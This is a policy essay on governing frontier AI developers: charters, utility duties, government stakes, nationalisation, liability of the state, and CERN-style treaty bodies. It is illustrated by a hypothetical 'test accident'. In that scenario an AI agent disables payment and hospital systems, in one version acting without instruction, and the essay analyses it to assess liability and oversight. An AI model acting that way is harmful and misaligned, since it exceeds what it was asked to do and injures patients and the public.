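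A charter can expire, which gives the state a regular chance to change the terms. Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and imposed new rules on how it governed its Indian territory. When Parliament renewed the charter in 1813, it ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India, and it stopped the company's trading from 1834. But the state took more than 150 years to assert this control over the company, which had its own army.

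National banks in the United States are a more modern example of chartering. A bank's founders can choose a state charter or apply for a national one from the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official. The Comptroller examines the proposed managers, capital and business plan, and can later restrict the bank, remove its officers or close it. In return, federal law overrides state laws that significantly interfere with the bank's powers, and state officials generally cannot inspect it.

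Unlike ordinary incorporation, a federal charter for AI developers could fix the company's purpose so that directors and shareholders could not drop it by amending their own documents, as xAI did with its public benefit status. A charter could also replace ordinary bankruptcy with receivership. When a national bank fails, a government receiver takes it over and often reopens it under a new owner within days. A receiver for an AI developer could immediately secure the weights of a dangerous model and keep safer services running for customers who depended on them.

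A charter could make shareholders liable for some of a developer's debts. Until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed national bank could owe its creditors an extra sum, up to the face value of their shares. Suppose investors had put $60 billion into the developer in the test accident and the law made them liable for the same amount again. Receivers of failed banks collected only about half of what they demanded from shareholders. At that rate the rule would add $30 billion, and victims could recover $72 billion, or 36 percent of their losses, instead of 21 percent. Investors would demand a higher return for the risk, which would make frontier models more expensive to build.

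The drawback of a charter is that it would give developers privileges. They would want something in exchange for accepting its terms, most likely exemption from state law, and a charter that gave a few companies exclusive rights would protect them from competition. The government might also come to depend on a chartered developer so heavily that it could not credibly threaten to revoke the charter.

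### Utility and common carrier duties

A public utility, such as an electricity company, must serve everyone in its area on reasonable terms, at prices that a commission approves. A common carrier, such as a railway or telephone company, must accept customers without unreasonable discrimination. Governments usually impose these duties where customers have little choice of supplier.

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply this tradition to AI in an article calling for an antimonopoly approach. They treat AI as a stack of markets, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications, and some layers have only a few strong companies. They propose rules drawn from the law of utilities and networks, including duties to treat customers equally, separation between businesses at different layers, and publicly provided alternatives. Separation would stop a cloud company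 from favouring its own models over those of rivals that rent its computers. It would affect Google most, because Google makes chips, rents out computing and develops frontier models.

These proposals mainly address economic power, and their effect on safety is mixed. A duty to serve every customer could discourage a developer from cutting off a suspicious customer who had not yet broken a law, which is the decision that matters in version A of the test accident. A statute could allow refusals for safety reasons, but companies could then use safety as an excuse for refusing competitors. Price regulation might also reward developers for building ever larger data centres, because a company that is allowed to earn a set return on its investment profits from investing more.

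Utility status could, however, help compensate accident victims. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after wildfires left it facing claims that it expected to exceed $30 billion. It kept selling electricity because its customers had no alternative, and it agreed to settlements of about $25.5 billion. California also created a fund of about $21 billion for later fires, with half the money coming from utilities' shareholders and half from their customers. An AI company with utility status and a protected market might be able to pay accident victims by raising its prices. In a competitive market, its customers would leave if it did so.

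### Designation as systemically important

After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of financial regulators designate nonbank companies as threats to financial stability. The Federal Reserve supervises designated companies, which must meet capital requirements and plan for their own orderly failure.

The council designated only four companies under this power, and all four had lost the status by the end of 2018. The insurer MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not considered what the status would cost the company. GE Capital shed the status by selling most of its business, and the council released the other two. The companies had strong rights to notice, a hearing and court review, and it was easier for the government to drop the designations than to defend each one.

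The capital rules would be the most useful part for AI developers. Government bonds set aside for claims would keep most of their value after an accident, when chips and model weights may lose much of theirs. A planning duty could also settle in advance who would take control of the weights. As in banking, however, investors may treat designation as a sign that the government would rescue the company, and take less care over its risks.

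### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

A government can also use its power as a buyer. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating over the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically used for foreign adversaries.

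Hegseth announced that military contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no authority to ban dealings unrelated to defence work, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The government had made two supply chain designations under different statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, and the courts disagreed.

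Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond, and had exceeded its authority under a statute that Congress wrote to deal with covert sabotage. She noted that the day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the official who had written its only supporting analysis told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had also proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology. Lin found it hard to reconcile treating the company as essential with treating it as a threat.

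On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the question under this statute was "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would fail during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

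The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

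The majority's reading matters for safety beyond this contract because every careful developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If openly doing so can make a company a supply chain risk, the government can punish safeguards it dislikes. The Pentagon reasonably wants reliable software, but it could buy from someone else. A general duty to serve all lawful customers, as common carriers have, would raise the same conflict, since Anthropic might then have had no right to refuse the two uses.

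### The June 2026 release restrictions

The federal government's control over releases began with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). It asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other partners receive them, down from 90 days in a May draft. The National Security Agency sets a classified benchmark that determines which models are covered (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

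Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI was then preparing to release GPT-5.6, which both the company and the administration considered as capable as Mythos. At the White House's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

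OpenAI had agreed to every step, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the measures together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The organisation often criticises Trump, but Ball, who had served in his White House, reached the same conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

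A licensing statute would normally tell applicants what standard to meet, give officials a deadline and require reasons for a refusal. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for its review in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026). It was also unclear which agency was responsible, since the White House dealt with OpenAI and the Commerce Department with Anthropic. Such uncertainty is expensive for developers. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's point that they earn much of a model's revenue in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay costs them a good part of it.

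Companies also have little to appeal, because courts normally review an agency's final decision, and a request that a company accepts is not one. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute, which may be why the administration relied on requests. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies, so Anthropic would have needed a harder argument, for instance that the order violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the department's powers. A developer that sues must still deal with the same officials over its next model.

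Secrecy makes favouritism possible. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. No such abuse has come to light, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. The organisation accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a release, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the security benchmark classified but publishing a simple test, based on computing or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review them.

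The informal system would nonetheless have given officials a better chance of stopping the test accident than any of the state laws would have. In the 30-day review, officials look for models that are good at cyberattacks, and an agent that could disable payment and hospital systems would probably have qualified. They might have limited it to a few trusted customers, which would have made version A much less likely. They would have been less likely to foresee version B, because a test that shows a model can attack a hospital may not show whether it would do so uninstructed. If officials had approved the release anyway, the victims would have had little chance of compensation from the government, whose immunity covers most decisions that involve policy judgment.

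## Government stakes, nationalisation and wide share ownership

The reviews of June 2026 gave the White House influence over AI releases although it owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic. A government can also gain influence by becoming an owner. It might hold a few percent of the shares and leave the managers alone, hold a veto over specific decisions, take half of the votes, or run the project itself. More ownership generally gives officials more power to stop a release. It has much less effect on liability for accidents, because victims can still sue a company that the state partly owns, though they have to sue the state if it runs the project.

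### A passive stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It paid with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received. According to Intel, the government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on nearly everything. A warrant lets it buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel's holding in its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent.

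The government's stake in Intel gives it money but hardly any control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), the stake was worth $61.7 billion at its peak in June 2026 and $27.1 billion on 1 December. A stake on the same terms would not have allowed the government to stop the test accident or given it a right to see the test results.

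A passive owner can still put pressure on a company by other means. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents about how the Intel deal came about. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, has sued, alleging extortion. Intel says its board negotiated and won better terms. The court has set a hearing for 10 December 2026.

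The department says the law that funded the grants lets it enter into such "transactions as may be necessary". Even if a court disagreed, the government might keep the shares. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand 79.9 percent of the insurer AIG in return for its 2008 rescue loan, but awarded the shareholders nothing. An appeals court later held that they could not bring the claim.

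In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a US government stake in the company, reportedly 5 percent. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw the stake as a way to give the public a share of the gains from AI and wanted other developers to give up similar stakes. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, none had indicated that it would. Trump has since said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

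Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that a 5 percent stake in the six largest AI companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the rest gained 10 percent a year in value, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade. They consider this far too little, since Social Security alone will need an extra $2.6 trillion by 2032. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which replenishes itself.

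### A golden share

A golden share gives its holder more control than a passive stake and can cost nothing. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025, the American government obtained a golden share as a condition of the sale. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, or shut factories, according to Fortune (2025). S&P Global reports that the government may also appoint one independent director.

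U.S. Steel's charter gives the veto to Trump by name. Spotlight PA (2025) quotes the charter, which requires the written consent of Donald J. Trump or his designee while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. In a letter in the Federal Register, Trump designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise these powers. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary said that the president would block it.

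A golden share in an AI developer could give a government a veto over releasing a model that had failed a government test, transferring weights abroad, or abolishing an internal safety body. At Anthropic, the veto over abolishing a safety body would prevent the founders from dissolving the trust on their own. A government could negotiate these terms with one company in weeks, whereas a licensing statute might take years.

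But a golden share lacks the protections of a good licensing statute. The U.S. Steel list covers jobs and the company's name as well as security, and a president could trade consent to a model's release for something unrelated. Governments also need leverage to obtain the share, as Washington had when Nippon Steel needed its approval. The EU's Court of Justice has also struck down several golden shares for discouraging investors from other member states, though it has accepted narrow ones that protect security of supply.

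### Half of the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would go much further. The bill would impose a tax that companies pay in new shares, giving the Treasury 50 percent of each company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury. No cash would leave the company, but the existing owners' stake would fall from 100 to 50 percent. Later share issues would trigger more tax, so the public would also hold half of those new shares.

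The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate the two. Alphabet would have to separate from Google DeepMind, and SpaceX from xAI. A laboratory with no product would not owe the tax, and it also largely falls outside the state laws on frontier developers.

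A seven-member commission would vote the Treasury's shares. The president would choose its members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have to publish its votes and promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the companies' solvency. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals against the shareholders' financial interests, even if corporate law or a public benefit corporation's balancing duty required otherwise. The president could remove commissioners only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has cut back Congress's power to protect officials from removal.

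A government stake of exactly 50 percent amounts to control where thousands of small investors own the rest and many do not vote. At Anthropic it might produce deadlock, because the bill gives the Treasury half of every class of share. The Treasury would match the Long-Term Benefit Trust's holding of Class T shares, which elect most of the board, and the founders' votes in their own class. An evenly divided board could not order the chief executive to hold back a model, which would favour release.

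*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, defends the bill by arguing that AI companies built their models from the creative work of millions of people, who should therefore share the profits, and that the public should be able to slow AI down. A 5 percent annual payout on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

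Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first. Sanders could reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities, but Trump could veto it. Opponents would also argue in court that the tax is really a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires payment.

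### A single government project

A state could also run frontier development itself, on the model of the Manhattan Project. Supporters argue that a single project could pause for safety without falling behind a domestic rival, and that the state could protect model weights better than a startup could. Elected officials would make decisions of military importance.

The usual objection to nationalisation is that it would concentrate too much power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after Franklin Roosevelt died. AI could also automate policing, propaganda and intelligence analysis, so a leader who controlled the only advanced system might need few people's cooperation to stay in power.

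The United States has several legal routes to such a project, none of them simple. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before others, but not take a company over. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the steel mills to prevent a strike, because no statute authorised it.

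Congress could pass a new statute to nationalise a developer, but the Constitution would require fair compensation. Buying out Anthropic at its November 2026 valuation would cost more than $1 trillion, about as much as the United States spends on defence in a year. Government orders, contract conditions and export controls would cost far less and could give officials much of the same control. A partial takeover, which writers often call soft nationalisation, therefore seems more likely than a purchase. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no national government was publicly known to be running a frontier project.

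### The state as owner and regulator

The main objection to public ownership is that the government would have to regulate companies it owns. The second Trump administration has stakes in 41 companies by the Cato Institute's count, and Congress did not approve the programme, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that the referee now has a stake in some of the teams. OpenAI, for example, discussed giving the government shares while the White House was deciding when the company could release its best models.

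Evidence from other industries supports the worry. Until 2010, one American agency both collected royalties on offshore oil and enforced drilling safety. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster that year, the government split these jobs between separate bodies, partly because the agency had been too close to the industry. In a 2016 paper, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities regulated under two federal laws on air and drinking water. The public facilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties.

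Defenders can answer that the government should separate the owner from the regulator. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor through one ministry and has independent bodies to supervise drilling and safety. This has worked fairly well there, though it depends on politicians leaving the regulators alone. Defenders can also answer that an extra 5 percent changes little, since the federal corporate tax already takes 21 percent of every company's taxable profits. This answer is weaker, because a share price moves every day and an official can claim credit for it in a way that nobody does for tax receipts.

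Ownership can also lead a government to favour some companies over others. If the government held shares only in OpenAI, it would gain whenever officials delayed Anthropic. Equal stakes in every large developer, which OpenAI wanted, would remove that incentive, but the government would still be biased towards the industry as a whole and against new companies in which it had no shares. A president's own investments raise the same problem. CBS News reports that Trump, who was considering a government stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, personally holds tens of millions of dollars of its shares. The White House says that outside institutions manage them.

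With equal stakes in every developer, one owner would have representatives on every board. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that Sanders's commission would coordinate rivals even though the bill forbids it, because all its representatives would pursue the same goals. The ban may be a mistake on safety grounds. If the commission asked every developer to wait two months before releasing a dangerous kind of model, it would be coordinating their competitive conduct, but this is probably the most useful thing a common owner could do.

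Economists have generally found state-owned companies less efficient than comparable private ones. That is a stronger objection to a government project than to a stake like the one in Intel, whose managers remain in charge. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of the initial capital of TSMC, which became the world's leading maker of advanced chips. Stagnation might also be less harmful in frontier AI than in other industries. A slower developer is safer if its rivals slow down too, but if they don't, the state will lose its lead and most of its influence.

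A stake may also make a rescue more likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake in the* notes that the government would have more reason to bail OpenAI out if its finances failed. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to save an insolvent company. A later Congress could quickly repeal that ban, but it would have to vote to do so.

### When the defendant is the United States

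A company with a government shareholder keeps its own legal personality, assets and debts. In an 1824 case about a bank that Georgia partly owned, the US Supreme Court held that a government that becomes a shareholder in a trading company gives up its sovereign privileges in that company's business. A developer could therefore still be sued in the ordinary way whether the Treasury owned 5 or 50 percent of it. The Treasury, like other shareholders, could lose only its shares.

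If a federal agency ran the project, victims would have to sue the United States, which is immune unless Congress has consented to the suit. For accidents, Congress consented mainly through the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for the negligence of federal employees if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the act took place. A judge decides these cases without a jury and may not award punitive damages, and the courts do not allow strict liability. Successful claims are paid from a permanent Treasury appropriation, so the defendant cannot run out of money.

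The largest obstacle is the exception for discretionary functions. The United States is not liable for a decision, even a bad one, if officials had a real choice and the choice was of a kind that involves policy, such as weighing safety against cost. In 1947 a cargo of fertiliser that the government had produced for export exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. Victims claimed $200 million, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1953 because officials had decided how to make, label and ship the fertiliser as part of a plan. Two years later Congress passed a relief act that paid about $17 million.

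The exception does not apply when officials break a specific rule. In a 1988 case, the family of an infant who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the agency had no discretion to skip that step. A statute that required particular tests before a government laboratory released a model would therefore help victims sue as well as prevent accidents.

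Congress can also set up a government corporation that is easier to sue than a federal agency. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, is not covered by the Tort Claims Act. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a man injured by one of its power lines could sue it much as he would a private utility, without having to overcome the discretionary-function exception.

Public ownership also imposes constitutional limits. The First Amendment would stop a federal laboratory from refusing customers because of their political views, which a private developer may generally do. The Fourth Amendment would restrict how officials could search customers' conversations. People could request records under freedom of information law, though officials could withhold classified ones. Congress could stop the project by refusing to fund it.

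These limits would not apply to every company with public shareholders. In a 1995 case, the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government because a special law had created it for public purposes and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A developer under Sanders's bill would probably not meet that test.

### Contractors and compulsory orders

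A government project would probably rely on private companies, as the Manhattan Project did. DuPont built and ran the project's plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar, and the government promised to cover DuPont's losses. Federal agencies can still promise to pay contractors' liabilities for unusually hazardous work. Such a promise would help victims, because the company could then pay them more than its own assets are worth.

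Without one, the contractor may have a defence that leaves victims with nothing. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who had drowned in a helicopter sued its manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
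- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

An AI developer would struggle to meet the first condition. Engineers can specify which way a hatch opens, but a contract for an agent that can complete office tasks leaves most of the agent's behaviour unspecified. A government review before release would not help much either, because testing a finished model is different from approving its design. The defence looks stronger if an agency had told the developer to remove a particular safeguard and its absence caused the harm.

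The Defense Production Act gives broader protection, exempting everyone from liability for damages that result from complying with an order under it. Suppose the president used the act to make a developer supply an agent without its usual limits, and the agent then shut down a hospital. The developer could plead compliance, and the government could plead that the order was a policy decision. Each defence makes some sense, but together they might leave nobody liable. Congress could prevent this by making the government liable whenever it compels a company to act.

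### Suits in foreign courts

Foreign victims are in the worst position because the Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if American officials made the careless decision in Washington. A German hospital would therefore have no claim under the act.

The hospital might sue in Germany. Most countries' courts now refuse immunity to a foreign state for its commercial activity and grant it for acts of government. German courts look at the nature of the act, not its purpose. Any company can sell subscriptions to an AI agent, so the hospital would have a good argument that immunity does not apply. If the agent had belonged to an American military cyber unit, the hospital would almost certainly lose.

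Many countries also have an exception to state immunity for injuries on their own territory, but it is poorly suited to accidents caused from abroad. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's suit against Ethiopia over spyware on his computer, because part of the wrong had happened abroad. Suits by Americans harmed by a foreign state's AI system could fail for the same reason.

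Winning in court would not guarantee payment. A German court may seize a foreign state's commercial property, but not embassies, military bases or the bank accounts that support them, and American courts would not enforce the judgment against their own government. The remaining route is diplomacy. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting liability.

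### The test accident under state ownership

| Arrangement | Who could have stopped the release | American victims ($120 billion) | Foreign victims ($80 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Nobody new | Up to 21 cents on the dollar | Up to 21 cents on the dollar |
| Golden share | The government, if the list covers releases | Up to 21 cents | Up to 21 cents |
| Sanders's half share | The commission, if other directors agreed | Up to 21 cents, and perhaps money from the fund | Up to 21 cents |
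| Contractor with a *Boyle* defence | The agency in charge | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing in American courts |
| Federal agency | The president and other officials | Everything a court awards, or nothing | Nothing under the Tort Claims Act |

A government shareholder would lose its investment just when victims needed public money. If the developer had been worth $500 billion before the accident, a 5 percent stake would have fallen from $25 billion to nothing. Sanders's fund would be less exposed, because it would hold shares in the whole industry. If the accident halved the price of all AI shares, a $7 trillion fund would fall to $3.5 trillion. A year's distribution at that level would be $175 billion, enough to cover the $158 billion the developer could not pay. Congress would have to approve the spending, and the bill directs the money to the American people, so foreign victims would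 have no claim on it.

With a federal agency, the result for Americans depends almost entirely on the discretionary-function exception. If they proved carelessness against the private developer, they would collect about 21 percent of the court's award. Against the United States, they would collect the full award if the exception did not apply and nothing if it did. As a group, they would do better with the government if the chance of overcoming the exception was above 21 percent. The exception probably would not cover an engineer's failure to switch on a monitoring system. It would cover a deliberate decision to release the agent early because the country needed it, and that is probably the decision that mattered in version B, where the model acts without instruction.

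Officials who run a government project have better information than shareholders or licensing agencies, since the people who test the model work for them. But they may also be the most eager to use it. At OpenAI, the safety committee does not report to the chief executive who wants to release a model. A classified project would need a similar body, perhaps one that reported to Congress. If the president overruled that body, it could hardly appeal to the public.

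### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes an "open global investment" model, in which one or more listed companies would build the most advanced AI, and people, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy shares. In one version, each foreign state and its citizens could together hold up to, say, 20 percent. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with more votes would be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. The home government could still regulate the company, forbid a release or halt development, so a dangerous project would need the agreement of both the company and the government.

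Governments would also promise not to nationalise the companies, impose confiscatory taxes on them, or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom suggests several ways to make these promises credible. A company could put data centres and intellectual property in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything. Laws and treaties could protect its owners. At the extreme, data centres could be built to run only while enough countries in a group kept sending them coded messages, so that the group could shut them down if the United States broke its word. Wide ownership also gives politicians and wealthy people in many countries a personal reason to resist a government takeover.

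Bostrom argues that investors and governments already trust property law, while a new international body would take years to set up. Rival states that held shares might also feel less need to race. He claims this effect would be modest, since shares would not protect China if the United States refused to sell it the best models.

The corporate world has moved closer to his model since he described it in June 2025, because Anthropic and SpaceX have sold shares to the public. But their public investors received profits and little control. The export controls of June 2026 also showed how easily a government can interfere with a company it does not own.

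The protections could also obstruct a legitimate emergency response. After the test accident, American officials would want to secure every copy of the model at once. If the company had placed copies in four countries to stop the United States from seizing them all, those officials would need three other governments to act. Treaties could make an exception for safety, but a government that wanted the company would say it was acting for safety. Wide ownership would not give victims more money. Shareholders in a hundred countries have the same limited liability as shareholders in one, although foreign victims could reach more of the developer's property through their own courts.

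### Comparing inequality

Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for world wealth, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares, which are more concentrated. If a fraction *p* of humanity owned something equally and everyone else owned none of it, the coefficient would be 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's people, so a project they owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96.

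The arithmetic is right, and in one respect it favours the national project, because it assumes Americans would have equal influence over the project, which they would not. Taxes on dividends in many countries would further reduce the inequality of the shareholder model. But the comparison also assumes that ownership of AI companies would be spread like share ownership in general, whereas founders, employees and early investors hold much of a young company.

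Suppose a tiny group of insiders owns a fraction *s* of the company, and the rest is distributed like the world's shares, with a coefficient of 0.91. The overall coefficient is then 1 − (1 − *s*) × 0.09. This equals the national project's 0.958 when insiders own about 53 percent, and above that the shareholder model is more unequal. Voting power can reach that level at a smaller ownership stake. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, which would give a coefficient of 0.955 if outside investors held all the other votes in the same pattern as the world's shares. The founders also own many of those votes, so the actual figure is higher.

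The ranking reverses if it is based on how much would belong to the 1 percent of the world's people who own the most. In the national project, any 1 percent of the world's people who were all American would own 24 percent. Under Bostrom's model, the richest 1 percent would presumably buy almost half of the shares, since he notes that they own almost half of the world's wealth. His model would include people in more countries, but the national project would include Americans too poor to buy shares. Most of the world's poor would own almost nothing under either.

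The score depends heavily on how many countries take part. Americans and EU citizens together make up nearly 10 percent of humanity, so a project they owned equally would score about 0.90, as low as Bostrom's most favourable estimate for shares.

### The early investors

Some readers objected that the model would legitimise the power and fortunes of the people who started the AI race. One critic had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the danger. This critic thought that founders and early backers had made the world less safe, and that it would be unfair to reward them with exceptional wealth or influence over the future. Public share sales would raise the value of the shares they already own.

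Bostrom answered that these people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still regulate the companies, forbid profitable activities that harmed others, and tax the largest fortunes more heavily. His example was an extra 10 percent on gains above $1 trillion. A rate close to 100 percent would be confiscation and would contradict the model.

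His reply deals better with money than with control. A tax on gains leaves a founder's special voting rights in place, and it is collected after the decisions that the critics fear. A government could solve part of this problem without confiscating anything, for instance by requiring those rights to expire a fixed number of years after a company lists. Bostrom's example, however, includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each, and founders would be more likely to accept a worldwide share sale if it let them keep control.

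## International organisations that build AI

A company has one home government, even if it has shareholders in many countries. States that want to share control of a developer can set one up as an international organisation by signing a treaty. Most international organisations coordinate governments or write standards, but a few build expensive technology. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has done so since the 1950s, and Intelsat launched the first global system of communications satellites. Proposals for a joint AI project often mention both, though Bostrom prefers listed companies. A treaty body could give many governments a say over a dangerous release, but it could also leave the victims of an accident with no court to go to.

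### What a treaty creates

Governments negotiate a founding treaty, sign it and then ratify it, usually after a vote in parliament. The organisation exists once enough of them have ratified. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) required ratification by seven states, including Switzerland, that together accounted for at least 75 percent of the contributions. It was ready for signature in July 1953 and took effect in September 1954.

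CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote in the Council, which sets policy. The Council decides most questions by simple majority. It needs the approval of two-thirds of the members voting to pass the budget, and two-thirds of all members to appoint or dismiss the Director-General, who runs the laboratory. The Director-General and the staff may not take instructions from any government. Since 1961, members have been able to leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which they give notice, unless they have agreed to stay in a particular programme for a minimum period.

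CERN has international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties directly under international law, so it can sign agreements with states. It can also own buildings, make contracts and go to court in its member countries, as a company can. A 2004 agreement among its members, published by the UK government as the *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007), prevents national courts from hearing cases about CERN's official activities, a protection companies lack. The immunity does not cover accidents involving CERN's vehicles, the enforcement of certain arbitration awards, or counterclaims in a case that CERN has brought, and CERN's Council can waive it in a particular case.

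A separate immunity protects CERN's property from seizure, wherever it is. Police and inspectors may not enter the site without the Director-General's consent. In a fire, they can presume consent if there is no time to ask. CERN pays no direct taxes, and its staff pay an internal tax instead of national income tax. Staff have immunity for their official acts, even after they leave.

These privileges are meant to stop a laboratory's host country from controlling it through its courts, police or tax office. Without them, Switzerland could gain power over a project that twenty other governments pay for. CERN also makes its own internal law. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* lists its staff, financial and safety rules, and a health insurance and pension system that replaces the national ones. Employees take contract disputes to an international tribunal in Geneva.

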